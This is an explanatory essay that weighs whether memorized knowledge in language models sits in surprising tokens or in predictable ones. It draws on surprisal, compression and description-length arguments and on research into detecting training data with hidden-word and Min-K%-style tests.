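# Is memorized knowledge concentrated in surprising tokens or spread across predictable ones?

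## Surprisal, memorization and the two views

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Much of what it learns is general, such as grammar, stock phrases and the usual structure of a recipe or news report, but some is specific. Researchers call it memorization when a model can reproduce a specific text, such as a paragraph from a novel or a stranger's telephone number, because that text was in its training data. People disagree about where in a text the memorized part lies. One view is that it lies in words that are hard to predict, such as names, dates and figures. Another is that it should lie in predictable words at least as much as in surprising ones, because a model predicts memorized text easily.

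Removing knowledge from a trained model, or withholding it from one still in training, requires choosing which words to act on. Acting on the words that carry the unwanted knowledge removes it, but *Learning What to Forget* (2026) argues that acting on function words, punctuation and stock continuations can damage the model's general language ability.

### Next-token prediction and surprisal

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes the first stage of training, in which the model receives the opening of a document and learns to predict the next token. The documents include web pages, books and other text the developer has collected. At every position, the model produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

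Surprisal, a measure that goes back to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948, turns that probability into a score:

surprisal = −log₂ p(token, given everything before it)

A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits. Each halving of the probability adds a bit, and a token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero. Standard training minimizes the total surprisal over all the tokens in the training text, so this total falls as the model trains.

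Take the sentence "The vet called the cat Mortimer." A model that has never met it might assign probabilities like these, which are invented:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 |
| vet | 1/2,048 | 11 |
| called | 1/32 | 5 |
| the | 1/4 | 2 |
| cat | 1/8 | 3 |
| Mortimer | 1/4,096 | 12 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The sentence comes to 37 bits, and two words account for 23 of them, for different reasons. "Mortimer" is a detail that nothing earlier suggests. "Vet" comes so early that the model has almost no context, and most nouns would have scored high there. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), a method for removing memorized text, leaves the opening tokens of a passage alone for this reason.

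### Surprise and uncertainty

Surprisal depends on which token appears at a position. Predictive entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens that could appear there, weighted by the model's probabilities.

predictive entropy = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

Entropy is low when the model is confident and high when it is uncertain. Entropy and surprisal often move together, but surprisal can be high even when entropy is low. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 255/256 and "Sydney" the remaining 1/256. Its entropy is about 0.04 bits. If the next word in the document is "Sydney", which is a mistake, the surprisal is 8 bits, about two hundred times its expected value.

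A model can be uncertain about the next token and still predict it correctly. Suppose a model assigns probability 1/4 to "Felix" after "The vet called the cat" and spreads the rest evenly over 192 other names. The entropy is 6.5 bits. If "Felix" comes next, the model's top guess was correct and the surprisal is only 2 bits.

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, calculate how far surprisal and entropy can differ. If the true token has probability 1/2, its surprisal is 1 bit. If the remaining probability is all on one other token, the entropy is also 1 bit, the minimum for that surprisal. If it is spread evenly over the rest of a vocabulary of, say, 65,537 tokens, the entropy is 9 bits.

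Real training data often contains tokens that a model finds improbable because it confidently predicts something else. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's own text with outside text of the kind developers use to train a finished model further on a narrow subject. The outside text contained a prominent cluster of tokens with low probability and low entropy. When the researchers stopped training the model to predict tokens in the bottom 15 percent on both measures, nearly all the usual loss of general ability disappeared. They argue that low probability alone cannot show whether a model is uncertain or confident in a different answer.

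As a result, two papers use the word "surprising" differently. *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens* (2024) reserves it for tokens where the model was confident and wrong, on the ground that a low probability means little where the model was uncertain anyway. "Mortimer" would not qualify, because any cat's name would have had a low probability. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, use the word for any token hard to predict from its context. The dispute over memorized knowledge concerns surprising tokens in this broader sense.

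### Three things that go by the name of memorized knowledge

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "memorized", which covers at least three things.

The plainest kind of memorization is verbatim, in which a model continues a page of a novel exactly as printed. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) separates this from factual memorization, in which the model can put the content in other words. It tests factual memorization by asking a model questions about facts that appeared in its training only inside documents. In models trained on invented documents about fictional events, the conditions that favoured one kind of memorization did not necessarily favour the other. Bare structured lists of facts, the most succinct form, improved the models' answers least, and varied documents containing the same facts worked better.

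*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes facts such as one person's phone number or birthday as arbitrary, meaning that no pattern in the data would let a model work them out. A model that reliably produces such a fact has therefore stored it. The paper shows that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should give false answers on at least 20 percent of birthdays.

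General knowledge, such as the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany, appears in many documents, and no single one of them matters much. A fact's form doesn't show whether it is general knowledge. Hartmann and colleagues point out that an emergency service's number looks just like a private number, although the first is useful for a model to know and the second may be a leak. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, borrow psychology's distinction between episodic memory of individual events and semantic memory of general knowledge. They would like models to have semantic memory but not episodic memory.

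Two definitions recur in the research. Extractable memorization means that a model reproduces a training passage when prompted with the words that preceded it. Counterfactual memorization is how much better a model predicts a text when that text was in its training data than when it was not. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), instead calls the first kind "discoverable" memorization and reserves "extractable" for cases where someone without access to the training data could construct a prompt that works.

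The definitions can classify the same sentence in opposite ways. A model will readily complete "The capital of Germany is", so the sentence passes the prompting test. But it scores close to zero on the counterfactual measure, because if one document containing it is deleted, the model can still learn it from all the others.

### The two views

Hu and colleagues state the surprising-token view most clearly: "High-information tokens concentrate the model's memorized knowledge", where high-information means high surprisal. They argue that the material people want removed from a model consists largely of uncommon names, dates of specific events and unusual connections between things, embedded in ordinary connecting language. Training lowers average surprisal across the whole body of text, so continuations that many documents support end up with higher probabilities than those found in only one.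 *Learning What to Forget* adds that a model would often produce the connecting language without ever having seen the document, which is a further reason to discount it. On this view, a model's knowledge of the vet's cat lies almost entirely in "Mortimer" rather than in words like "the".

*How much do language models memorize?* (2025) supports this at the level of whole documents. It reports that the training documents with the rarest words are typically the most memorized. Of the twenty most memorized sequences, seventeen contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew.

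The predictable-text view rests on the fact that a model can recite a passage reliably only if it gives a high probability to one token after another, because the probabilities multiply. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, note that fifty tokens at 90 percent each give only about a 0.5 percent chance of getting the whole passage right. They count a fifty-token passage as extracted when the chance is at least one in a thousand, and even that threshold requires a typical probability of 87 percent per token, or 0.2 bits of surprisal. The whole passage then carries at most about 10 bits, less than the 12 that "Mortimer" alone carried in the table above. A memorized passage may therefore contain very few tokens with high surprisal.

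Evidence on token frequency also partly supports the predictable-token view. *Memory Dial* (2026), which describes a way of training models with more or less pressure to memorize, sorted sequences by how common their tokens were. At the lowest pressure, common sequences had a negative log-likelihood, or surprisal, of 32.40, compared with 36.76 for rare ones, and common sequences had lower surprisal at every setting. But the surprisal of rare sequences fell the most as the pressure rose, by 7.07, which arguably supports the surprising-token view. Ranking whole sequences or documents by rarity or frequency also doesn't show which tokens within a text carry the memorized knowledge.

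Private details can also be easy to predict. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted models for email addresses and phone numbers. The models produced the right ones almost only when the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as the owner's name or a nearly identical fax number. Luo and colleagues attribute most of these successes to pattern completion rather than real memorization, so the finding only partly supports the view that memorized knowledge is spread across predictable tokens.

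### Which model, and which knowledge

Both views can be true of the same sentence if surprisal is measured with different models. The target model is the one being tested for memorization. The reference model, used for comparison, has had little or no exposure to the text. Suppose the table above shows the reference model's values, and the target model was trained on the sentence hundreds of times and now gives "Mortimer" a probability of 0.7 after "The vet called the cat", a surprisal of about half a bit. The name is then predictable under the target model but very surprising under the reference model. The difference of about 11.5 bits, called the surprisal drop, is a better sign of memorization than either model's surprisal alone.

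Ravichander and colleagues want a reference model that has not memorized the text, since training on it would distort the probabilities. No one can guarantee this for a large model, so they use BERT, which has 110 million parameters, because small models memorize much less. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) instead compares two helper models, for instance one trained on all the data and one trained only on the part to be kept, and selects the tokens on which their predictions differ.

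Hu and colleagues use only the target model, and their claim is relative. The least likely tokens in a memorized passage may still have high probabilities. "Mortimer", for example, could have a surprisal of only half a bit and still be more surprising than "the" and "cat". The claim is therefore compatible with the high probabilities that recitation requires. It does depend on the ranking holding under heavy memorization, for which Hu and colleagues offer a general argument and coloured examples from six settings. Koh and colleagues studied invented question-and-answer pairs and found that models predict some of the words that carry the answer with high confidence. A ranking by surprisal would miss those words.

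The kind of knowledge matters as much as the choice of model. Memorizing a passage word for word includes memorizing its common words, and a model that lost only the names could still reproduce most of the passage. For a random seven-digit phone number, a reference model that can predict only that digits are coming should have a surprisal of about 3.3 bits per digit, or 23 bits in all, while a target model that has memorized the number should be close to zero. For "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is", almost any competent model, including the reference model, has a surprisal close to zero. Neither high surprisal nor a drop in surprisal would identify "Berlin" as memorized, unless the reference model had not been trained on text about Germany.

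## The compression argument for surprising tokens

The theoretical case for surprising tokens starts from the fact that a program that predicts text well can also compress it. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode, so whatever the model learns about the text should reduce the number of bits. Training can save almost no bits on a word that the model already predicted well enough to encode in almost none.

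### Why a predictor is a compressor

*Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) demonstrates the link between prediction and compression with a guessing game. A person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and heard the right answer after every miss. The person guessed 89 of the 129 letters and spaces correctly. Claude Shannon then replaced each correctly guessed character with a dash, which left 40 characters. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses at the same points, could restore the whole passage from this "reduced text". Most of the misses fell on the first letter of a word or syllable, where the passage could most easily have gone a different way.

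A language model supplies probabilities instead of single guesses, and a technique from the 1970s called arithmetic coding turns them into a compressed file. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, describe the procedure. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and cuts it into slices, one for each possible token, each as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the slice for the token that actually came next, cuts that slice up according to the model's next set of probabilities, and carries on to the end of the text. The last slice is as wide as all the probabilities multiplied together. Any number inside it identifies the whole text, and a narrower slice takes more binary digits to pin down:

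code length = −log₂(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = the sum of the tokens' surprisals

Rounding adds less than two bits, however long the text is. The sentence about the vet's cat has 37 bits of surprisal and fits into 38 binary digits, while ordinary character encoding would use 256. The recipient needs the same model to decode the file, just as Shannon's reduced text can't be decoded without the twin.

Standard training lowers total surprisal, so it also trains the model to compress. Delétang and colleagues found that Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of its original size, compared with 32.3 percent for the standard compression program gzip. But decompressing the text also requires Llama 2, and when the researchers counted its parameters at two bytes each, the total was about fourteen times the original gigabyte.

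### Counting what the model has learned

A model could compress a telephone directory to almost nothing by storing the directory in its parameters, so a fair count has to include the model. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed choosing whichever model gives the shortest description of the observed data. The simplest way to apply this idea, now known as the minimum description length principle, is a two-part code:

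total description length = bits to describe the model + bits to describe the data using the model

Moving the directory into the model shortens the second part and lengthens the first.

Two-part codes work badly for neural networks if one writes out every parameter in full. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, imagine Alice sending Bob labels for 50,000 pictures he already has, with ten possible labels. Without a model, the labels take 166,000 bits. Sending a network with a million parameters, at 32 bits each, would take 32 million bits before Alice sent any labels.

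Prequential coding gives Bob the trained network without Alice sending him any parameters. Alice and Bob agree on a network and a training procedure. Alice sends the first few labels without using the network, both train identical copies on those labels, and they use the improved copies to encode and decode the next batch. They repeat this until the labels run out. Blier and Ollivier compressed the whole set of labels to 45,300 bits this way, about a quarter of the original size. Most of the extra bits needed for learning go to the early labels, which the network still predicts badly.

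Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the same scheme to estimate how much information a network has absorbed. For each piece of training data, they take its code length just before the network trains on it and subtract its code length under the finished network:

information absorbed ≈ Σ (surprisal just before training on the item − surprisal under the final model)

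This sum is the area between the curve of the model's average surprisal over training and the curve's final level. Each term is a drop in surprisal, measured against an earlier state of the same model. A token that the model already predicted well when it first appeared adds almost nothing to the sum, which is the theoretical basis for the view that memorized knowledge is concentrated in surprising tokens.

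A network can memorize random labels for every picture in its training set, but Blier and Ollivier point out that random labels cannot be compressed once the code length includes the model. Any bits saved on the labels must therefore go into describing the network. Likewise, the 23 bits saved on a random telephone number have to be stored in the parameters. A rule of grammar also takes up room in the parameters, but it saves bits in millions of sentences.

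### A ceiling on each token

The argument becomes exact for a single token. Call its surprisal s_ref under the reference model and s_target under the target model, so that its surprisal drop is s_ref − s_target. No probability can exceed 1, so no surprisal can fall below zero. The drop is largest when s_target is zero, which gives

surprisal drop ≤ s_ref

A token that the reference model gives a probability of 1/2 can therefore account for at most 1 bit of what the target model has learned. The limit is 0.15 bits at a probability of 90 percent and about 0.014 bits at 99 percent. A token can account for 10 bits only if the reference model gave it a probability below one in a thousand.

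High surprisal under the reference model allows a large drop but doesn't guarantee one. If a name appeared once in the target model's training data and the model didn't learn it, the name is as surprising after training as it was before. The drop also has no lower limit, because training can make a token less likely, which makes the drop negative.

The inequality only indirectly supports the method of Hu and colleagues, which ranks tokens by their surprisal under the target model, after the drop in surprisal has happened. A name that fell from 12 bits to half a bit dropped by nearly as much as the inequality allows, but it would still rank below an ordinary word that stayed at 1 bit.

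### Two worked examples

Suppose every entry in a directory of clinics ends with the words "or call us on" and a random seven-digit number. At 3.32 bits each, the digits cost about 23.2 bits before training. After the target model has memorized the entry, they might cost 0.1 bits each. The reference model has seen other directories and gives each of the four stock words a probability of 87 percent, or 0.2 bits. Even if the target model predicts those words perfectly, they can contribute only 0.8 bits between them. The digits account for about 97 percent of the drop. (Some models read several digits as a single token. The bits then sit on fewer tokens, but the total stays the same.)

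Suppose a page of prose has 400 ordinary words and ten rare names, each a single token. Training lowers the loss on each ordinary word from 1.5 bits to 0.5 and on each name from 12 bits to 2. The loss falls ten times as far on each name, but there are forty times as many ordinary words, so they account for 400 of the 500 bits saved.

| Part of the text | Tokens | Bits before | Bits after | Total drop | Drop per token |
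|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock words in the directory | 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Seven random digits | 7 | 23.2 | 0.7 | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary words on the page | 400 | 600 | 200 | 400 | 1 |
| Rare names on the page | 10 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 10 |

In both texts, the memorized bits at every token stay within the ceiling. In the directory, they are concentrated in the surprising tokens by any standard. On the page of prose, the names hold more bits per token, but the ordinary words hold 80 percent of the total. Someone who could act on only ten tokens should choose the names, but the rest of the page would still hold 400 bits.

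More thorough memorization would not shift the balance towards the names. If the target model could reproduce the page almost perfectly, every token's surprisal would be close to zero and every drop close to its maximum. The ordinary words would then account for nearly 600 bits and the names for nearly 120. In a fully memorized text, the memorized bits have the same distribution across tokens as surprisal under the reference model, and that distribution depends on the kind of text. The inequality therefore can't determine which tokens hold most of the memorized information. Only measurements on models trained with and without a text can show how the drop is divided between surprising and predictable tokens in practice.

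### Measuring memorization in bits

*How much do language models memorize?*, by John Morris and colleagues, applies this accounting to whole models. It divides the information a model contains about its training data into generalization, which is information about the process that produced the data, such as the rules of English or arithmetic, and unintended memorization, which is information about the particular dataset. A model that has learned to add can complete a sum from its training data without having memorized that sum.

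Morris and colleagues separate memorization from general knowledge by comparing code lengths. They take a training sequence's code length under a reference model, which stands in for general knowledge, and subtract its code length under either the target model or the reference model, whichever predicts the sequence better. The result is the total drop in surprisal from the reference model to the target model across the sequence, or zero if the target model does worse. A good reference model can also do addition, so the answer to an addition problem adds almost nothing to the measured memorization.

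With ordinary text, the answer depends on the choice of reference model. The researchers avoided this by first training models on random sequences, where there is nothing general to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. Encoding a sequence therefore takes 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. Knowledge of other sequences can't reduce this number, so any reduction must come from memorization.

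They trained small GPT-style models on larger and larger sets of these sequences and added up the bits saved. The total rose with the size of the dataset at first, because the models could memorize nearly everything, and then levelled off. The researchers take this plateau as the model's capacity, which grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits for each. A model with 20 million parameters could hold about 72 million bits, or 9 megabytes, which is enough for roughly 100,000 of the random sequences. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

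Other experiments have produced lower figures. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained models on 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits, some of which appeared far more often than others. They also found that capacity grows in proportion to model size, but at 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which follows Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels, found about 0.78. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact a thousand times, but 1 bit after a hundred. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra parameters trained on top of a finished model. It reports 2.00 bits per adapter parameter for one model and treats this as a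 lower bound, partly because training was short. The 3.6 figure is probably best read as a result for one family of models under one training regime.

Limited capacity doesn't by itself favour surprising tokens. Every token in the random sequences has the same surprisal, so the experiment can't show whether models favour surprising ones. Lowering the surprisal of one name by 10 bits should use about as much capacity as lowering the surprisal of ten ordinary words by 1 bit each, unless each separate item takes some extra capacity.

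Ordinary text gives a better reason to expect memorization to favour surprising tokens. When Morris and colleagues trained models on increasingly large collections of real text, unintended memorization rose until the models' capacity was full, then declined as they began to generalize. This is probably because a detail from one document saves bits only in that document, while a pattern common to thousands of documents saves bits in all of them. Once capacity runs short, training should favour the common patterns, and the document-specific information that remains should be mostly details those patterns don't predict, such as unusual names and numbers.

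Their finding that the documents with the rarest words tend to be the most memorized fits this expectation. They trained a 20-million-parameter model on 65,536 sequences of mostly English text and compared each sequence's unintended memorization with its TF-IDF score, which is high when a document contains words that seldom appear in the rest of the collection. The sequence with the highest score, a string of Japanese words, was the third most memorized, and the model could reproduce all of it from its first token.

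The fact that all but three of the top twenty sequences contained text in languages other than English is weaker evidence than it looks. Morris and colleagues describe these sequences as the most memorized, but their list is sorted by TF-IDF. In a mostly English collection, sorting by TF-IDF would put Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew text near the top regardless of what the model had memorized. The relationship across all the sequences doesn't have this problem.

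The ceiling on each token also applies to whole sequences, since a sequence can't lose more bits than it had under the reference model. Sequences full of rare words generally start with more bits to lose, so even a model that memorized every sequence equally thoroughly would show more memorization, in bits, for those sequences. That is still a real difference in how much the model has stored, and it agrees with the surprising-token view at the level of documents. But nearly every word of a Japanese sequence is rare in an English collection, so the result doesn't show whether the memorized bits on an ordinary English page are concentrated in the names.

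### What a count of bits leaves out

The ideal measure of a text's information content would be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. No general method can calculate this, so researchers substitute a trained model's code length, which can be much too large. For example, a short program can print a million digits of π, but a language model that predicts them no better than chance would need about 3.32 bits per digit.

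A surprisal drop is the difference between two such substitutes, and may be too large or too small. Suppose a training document contains the line "2,417 × 1,093 = 2,641,781". A reference model that can't multiply might need up to 23 bits to encode the answer, as many as for a random telephone number. If the target model has learned to multiply, it needs almost none. The drop is then about as large as for a memorized telephone number, although the target model has memorized nothing about this line. A reference model that could multiply would remove the error, but there may always be some other regularity that the target model has learned and the reference model hasn't.

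Finzi and colleagues raise a similar objection to their own formula. Each of its two code lengths can only overestimate the corresponding Kolmogorov complexity, so the difference between them is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. They also developed a more rigorous method, in which one model learns from text that another generates. The two methods mostly agreed on which datasets contain more to learn, but the simpler one typically gave figures several times larger. It is therefore safer to use the formula to compare texts than to rely on its absolute numbers.

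Bits also do not measure importance. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of transmitting a message. A stranger's telephone number and a random seven-digit order number both take 23 bits to encode. By Finzi and colleagues' measure, a configuration file full of random API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services, contains almost nothing worth learning, but its owner would not want a model to repeat it. Harm can also depend on very predictable words. In a cleaning guide that warns "Do not mix bleach with ammonia", a competent model assigns "not" a high probability, so the word takes only a small fraction of a bit to encode. Without that word, the warning becomes an instruction to make a toxic gas.

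## Surprising words as a test for memorized text

The best experimental support for the surprising-token view comes from attempts to find out what companies trained their models on. Most companies don't disclose this, and many commercial models return only text, without the probabilities needed to calculate surprisal. Ravichander and colleagues found that they could still detect memorized passages by hiding a few surprising words and checking whether the model could restore them.

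### Hiding words and restoring them

BERT, the small reference model, estimates how likely each word is given the words on both sides of it. The researchers keep words with a log-likelihood below −12, which in natural logarithms means a probability below about six in a million, or more than about 17 bits of surprisal. Alternatively, they keep words that BERT ranks below more than 2,000 other candidates. The words they found include "loam", in a sentence about a woman laying her head on soft ground, and "hexagon", in a joke about someone far outside the speaker's inner circle.

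They select up to ten words per passage, blank them out one at a time with the rest of the text intact, and prompt the target model to fill each gap. For fiction, they count a passage as memorized if the model restores at least two words, since it might get one right by luck.

A model can restore a missing word by working it out from the context or by remembering the passage. When the context gives almost no help, a correct answer more likely comes from memory. But BERT is far smaller than the models under test, and a word that BERT can't work out may be easy for GPT-4. For news articles, the researchers therefore tried adding a "knowledge filter", which discarded any word that small chatbots could restore.

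They tested the method on 8,000 passages of fiction. About half came from popular books, which they assumed the models had memorized, and the rest came from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. For comparison, they gave each model the first 50 words of a passage and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. In the table, precision is the percentage of flagged passages that came from the popular books, and recall is the percentage of popular-book passages that the test flagged.

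| Target model | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Continuing the passage | 56.8 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4 | Restoring improbable words | 81.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | Restoring characters' names | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Continuing the passage | 53.3 | 69.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Restoring improbable words | 75.8 | 11.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Restoring characters' names | 83.1 | 47.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | Continuing the passage | 53.2 | 34.7 |
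| Llama-2-70B | Restoring improbable words | 64.9 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | Restoring characters' names | 75.8 | 29.6 |

Guessing would give a precision of about 50 percent, so the continuation test was barely informative. On GPT-4, hiding improbable words identified almost as many of the popular-book passages as the continuation test did, with far fewer false alarms. On the other two models, it missed around nine passages in ten. The researchers also tried hiding characters' names, because names in fiction are known to be hard to predict. This worked better than hiding improbable words on all three models, so BERT's scores are evidently not the best guide to which words to hide.

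The GPT-4 figures also imply that about one in seven of the unseen passages passed the improbable-word test, so context must fairly often be enough to guess a surprising word. A model can also learn about a famous book without memorizing the passage being tested. One of the hidden words was "Silmarils", in a passage that mentions Tolkien's villain Morgoth, and a model could have learned that connection from essays and fan pages.

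The results for journalism were weaker. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and submitted a hundred articles that it said GPT-4 had memorized. Ravichander and colleagues mixed these with a hundred CNN articles from 2023. Using hidden words that BERT ranked low, they flagged 68 articles with GPT-4, 44 of them from the Times. The knowledge filter raised precision from 65 to 70 percent but cut the number of flagged articles to 20. With GPT-3.5, continuing the article was more precise than the best hidden-word test, at 60 percent against 54 percent. After filtering, the hidden-word test flagged eight articles, three of them from the Times.

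### Detecting memory and locating it

In another experiment, the researchers controlled what the model had seen by further training GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions it had probably never encountered. The share of improbable words the model restored rose from 17 percent before this training to 90 percent after it. On an earlier test, in which ChatGPT picks "informative" words to hide, the share rose from 39 to 89 percent.

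Training raised the share of improbable words the model could restore by 73 percentage points, compared with 50 for the other set. After training, the model restored both sets equally well. The improbable words gave the clearer signal of training because the model could restore fewer of them beforehand.

The example of the vet's cat shows why surprising words make good evidence of memorization. "Mortimer" has a surprisal drop of 11.5 bits, so the target model is about 2,900 times as likely as the reference model to restore the name. The reference model already gives the second "the" a probability of 1/4, so even a target model with perfect recall is only four times as likely to restore it, a drop of 2 bits.

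But the words that best reveal memorization need not hold most of the memorized information. On the page of prose in the previous section, ten names would make the best test, although the 400 ordinary words held 80 percent of the memorized bits. The hidden-word test can't show whether a model has memorized the ordinary words, because it rarely hides them. The prompt for fiction and news even rules out pronouns, prepositions and conjunctions as answers. Different tests also find different texts. With GPT-4, tests based on names, improbable words and continuations each identified some passages that the other two missed.

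### Reading the target model's own surprisal

When a model does reveal its probabilities, there is no need to hide anything. Researchers can measure the target model's surprisal at every token and use it for membership inference, that is, to decide whether the text was in the training data. The best-known test of this kind is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, based on a simple hypothesis. A text the model has never seen will probably contain a few words it finds very unlikely, and a text from its training data probably won't. The test takes the least likely k percent of tokens, usually 20 percent, and averages their log-probabilities:

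Min-K% score = average of log p(token, given everything before it) over the least likely k% of tokens

A score close to zero suggests that the text was in the training data. Each entry in the clinic directory has four stock words followed by seven random digits. The most surprising 20 percent of these eleven tokens is about two tokens. In an unseen entry, both would be digits with a surprisal of 3.3 bits each, so the score would be −3.3. In a memorized entry, even the most surprising tokens would have a surprisal of only about 0.1 bits, so the score would be about −0.1.

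Like Hu and colleagues, Shi and colleagues pick out the tokens to which the target model assigns the lowest probabilities, but they use them in almost the opposite way. Hu and colleagues treat memorized knowledge as concentrated in these tokens, while Shi and colleagues treat very low probabilities there as evidence that the model was not trained on the text. The two approaches are compatible only if even the least likely tokens in a memorized passage are still fairly probable.

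Shi and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. On WikiMIA, their collection of Wikipedia articles, Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72, compared with 0.67 for a test that uses the average surprisal of all tokens. On passages from books, with GPT-3, Min-K% Prob scored 0.88, compared with 0.84 for the all-token test.

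Ravichander and colleagues also found that, for Llama-2-70B, precision rose when they used only the most surprising tokens. It was 96.5 percent with all the tokens, 98.0 percent with the most surprising fifth, and 99.5 percent with the most surprising twentieth, at nearly the same recall. The gain was small because precision was already high with all the tokens.

A text can also have low surprisal because it is easy to predict. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% Prob tends to misclassify unseen text made of common words as training data. *Fine-tuning can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the opposite error also occurs, since training texts may contain rare tokens that stay surprising.

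Several later tests try to solve this by taking the model's uncertainty into account. Min-K%++ compares each token's surprisal with the predictive entropy at that position. Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, give a formula that amounts to

token score = (predictive entropy − surprisal) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the surprisals the model considers possible there. The test then averages the lowest k percent of these scores. In the earlier examples, "Sydney" as the capital of Australia scores about −16, because the model was almost certain of "Canberra". "Felix" scores about +1.7, because the model gave it a decent probability despite being very uncertain. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, similarly subtract a share of the entropy from the surprisal. They reason that a correct prediction is better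 evidence of training when the model had many plausible alternatives.

*Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens* introduces SURP, a method that averages log-probabilities over only the tokens where the model was confident and wrong, meaning its prediction had low entropy but the actual token had low probability. For example, suppose a web page wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital. A model that has memorized the page should give "Sydney" a high probability there, so a confident prediction of "Canberra" suggests that it hasn't memorized the page.

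Combining low entropy with low probability identified text the model had seen better than either alone. On passages from the middle of books, the best combination reached an AUC of 0.65, compared with about 0.52 for low entropy alone and about 0.56 for low probability alone. Improbability alone was a weak guide to what the model had seen, which qualifies the view that memorized knowledge is concentrated in surprising tokens.

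Kwak and Kim conclude that the signal is spread over stretches of text rather than confined to isolated tokens, and their results provide some evidence for this. Their test measures how far each token falls short of the model's top guess, then averages this gap over a few neighbouring tokens. With Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, averaging raised the AUC from 0.723 to 0.748, but only to 0.729 when they shuffled the tokens first. The effect is small, but it is hard to explain if the model had memorized only scattered names and numbers.

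### How the tests have fared

Many of the high scores come from collections that use dates to separate seen from unseen text. The training articles in WikiMIA date from before 2017 and the unseen ones from 2023 or later, so a test can succeed by detecting differences between old and new writing. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, cite earlier work in which a simple classifier used vocabulary to separate seen from unseen text in such collections almost perfectly, without using the language model. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that the fiction experiment with GPT-4 has the same weakness. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) uses a harder version of WikiMIA, which reduces the difference between old and new writing by pairing earlier and later versions of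 Wikipedia articles.

Scores fall sharply when the seen and unseen texts come from the same source. Kwak and Kim tested Min-K%++ on Pythia-12B and found an AUC of 0.726 on 64-word passages from WikiMIA. The AUC was 0.579 on Wikipedia text from MIMIR, which takes its seen and unseen texts from the training and test portions of one dataset, and 0.517 on general web pages.

In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) ran a similar check on the later stages of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. They trained a model from the open Olmo 3 family on more than 2.5 million examples, after setting some aside at random. The best of the twelve tests they compared, Min-K%++, had an average AUC of 0.529. Min-K% Prob and the plain average of surprisal both scored 0.514. Classifiers given only the text, without access to the model, did about as well, at 0.52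 to 0.53. The model probably retained very little of most individual examples, so these results don't show which tokens hold the memorized knowledge when a model has memorized a text.

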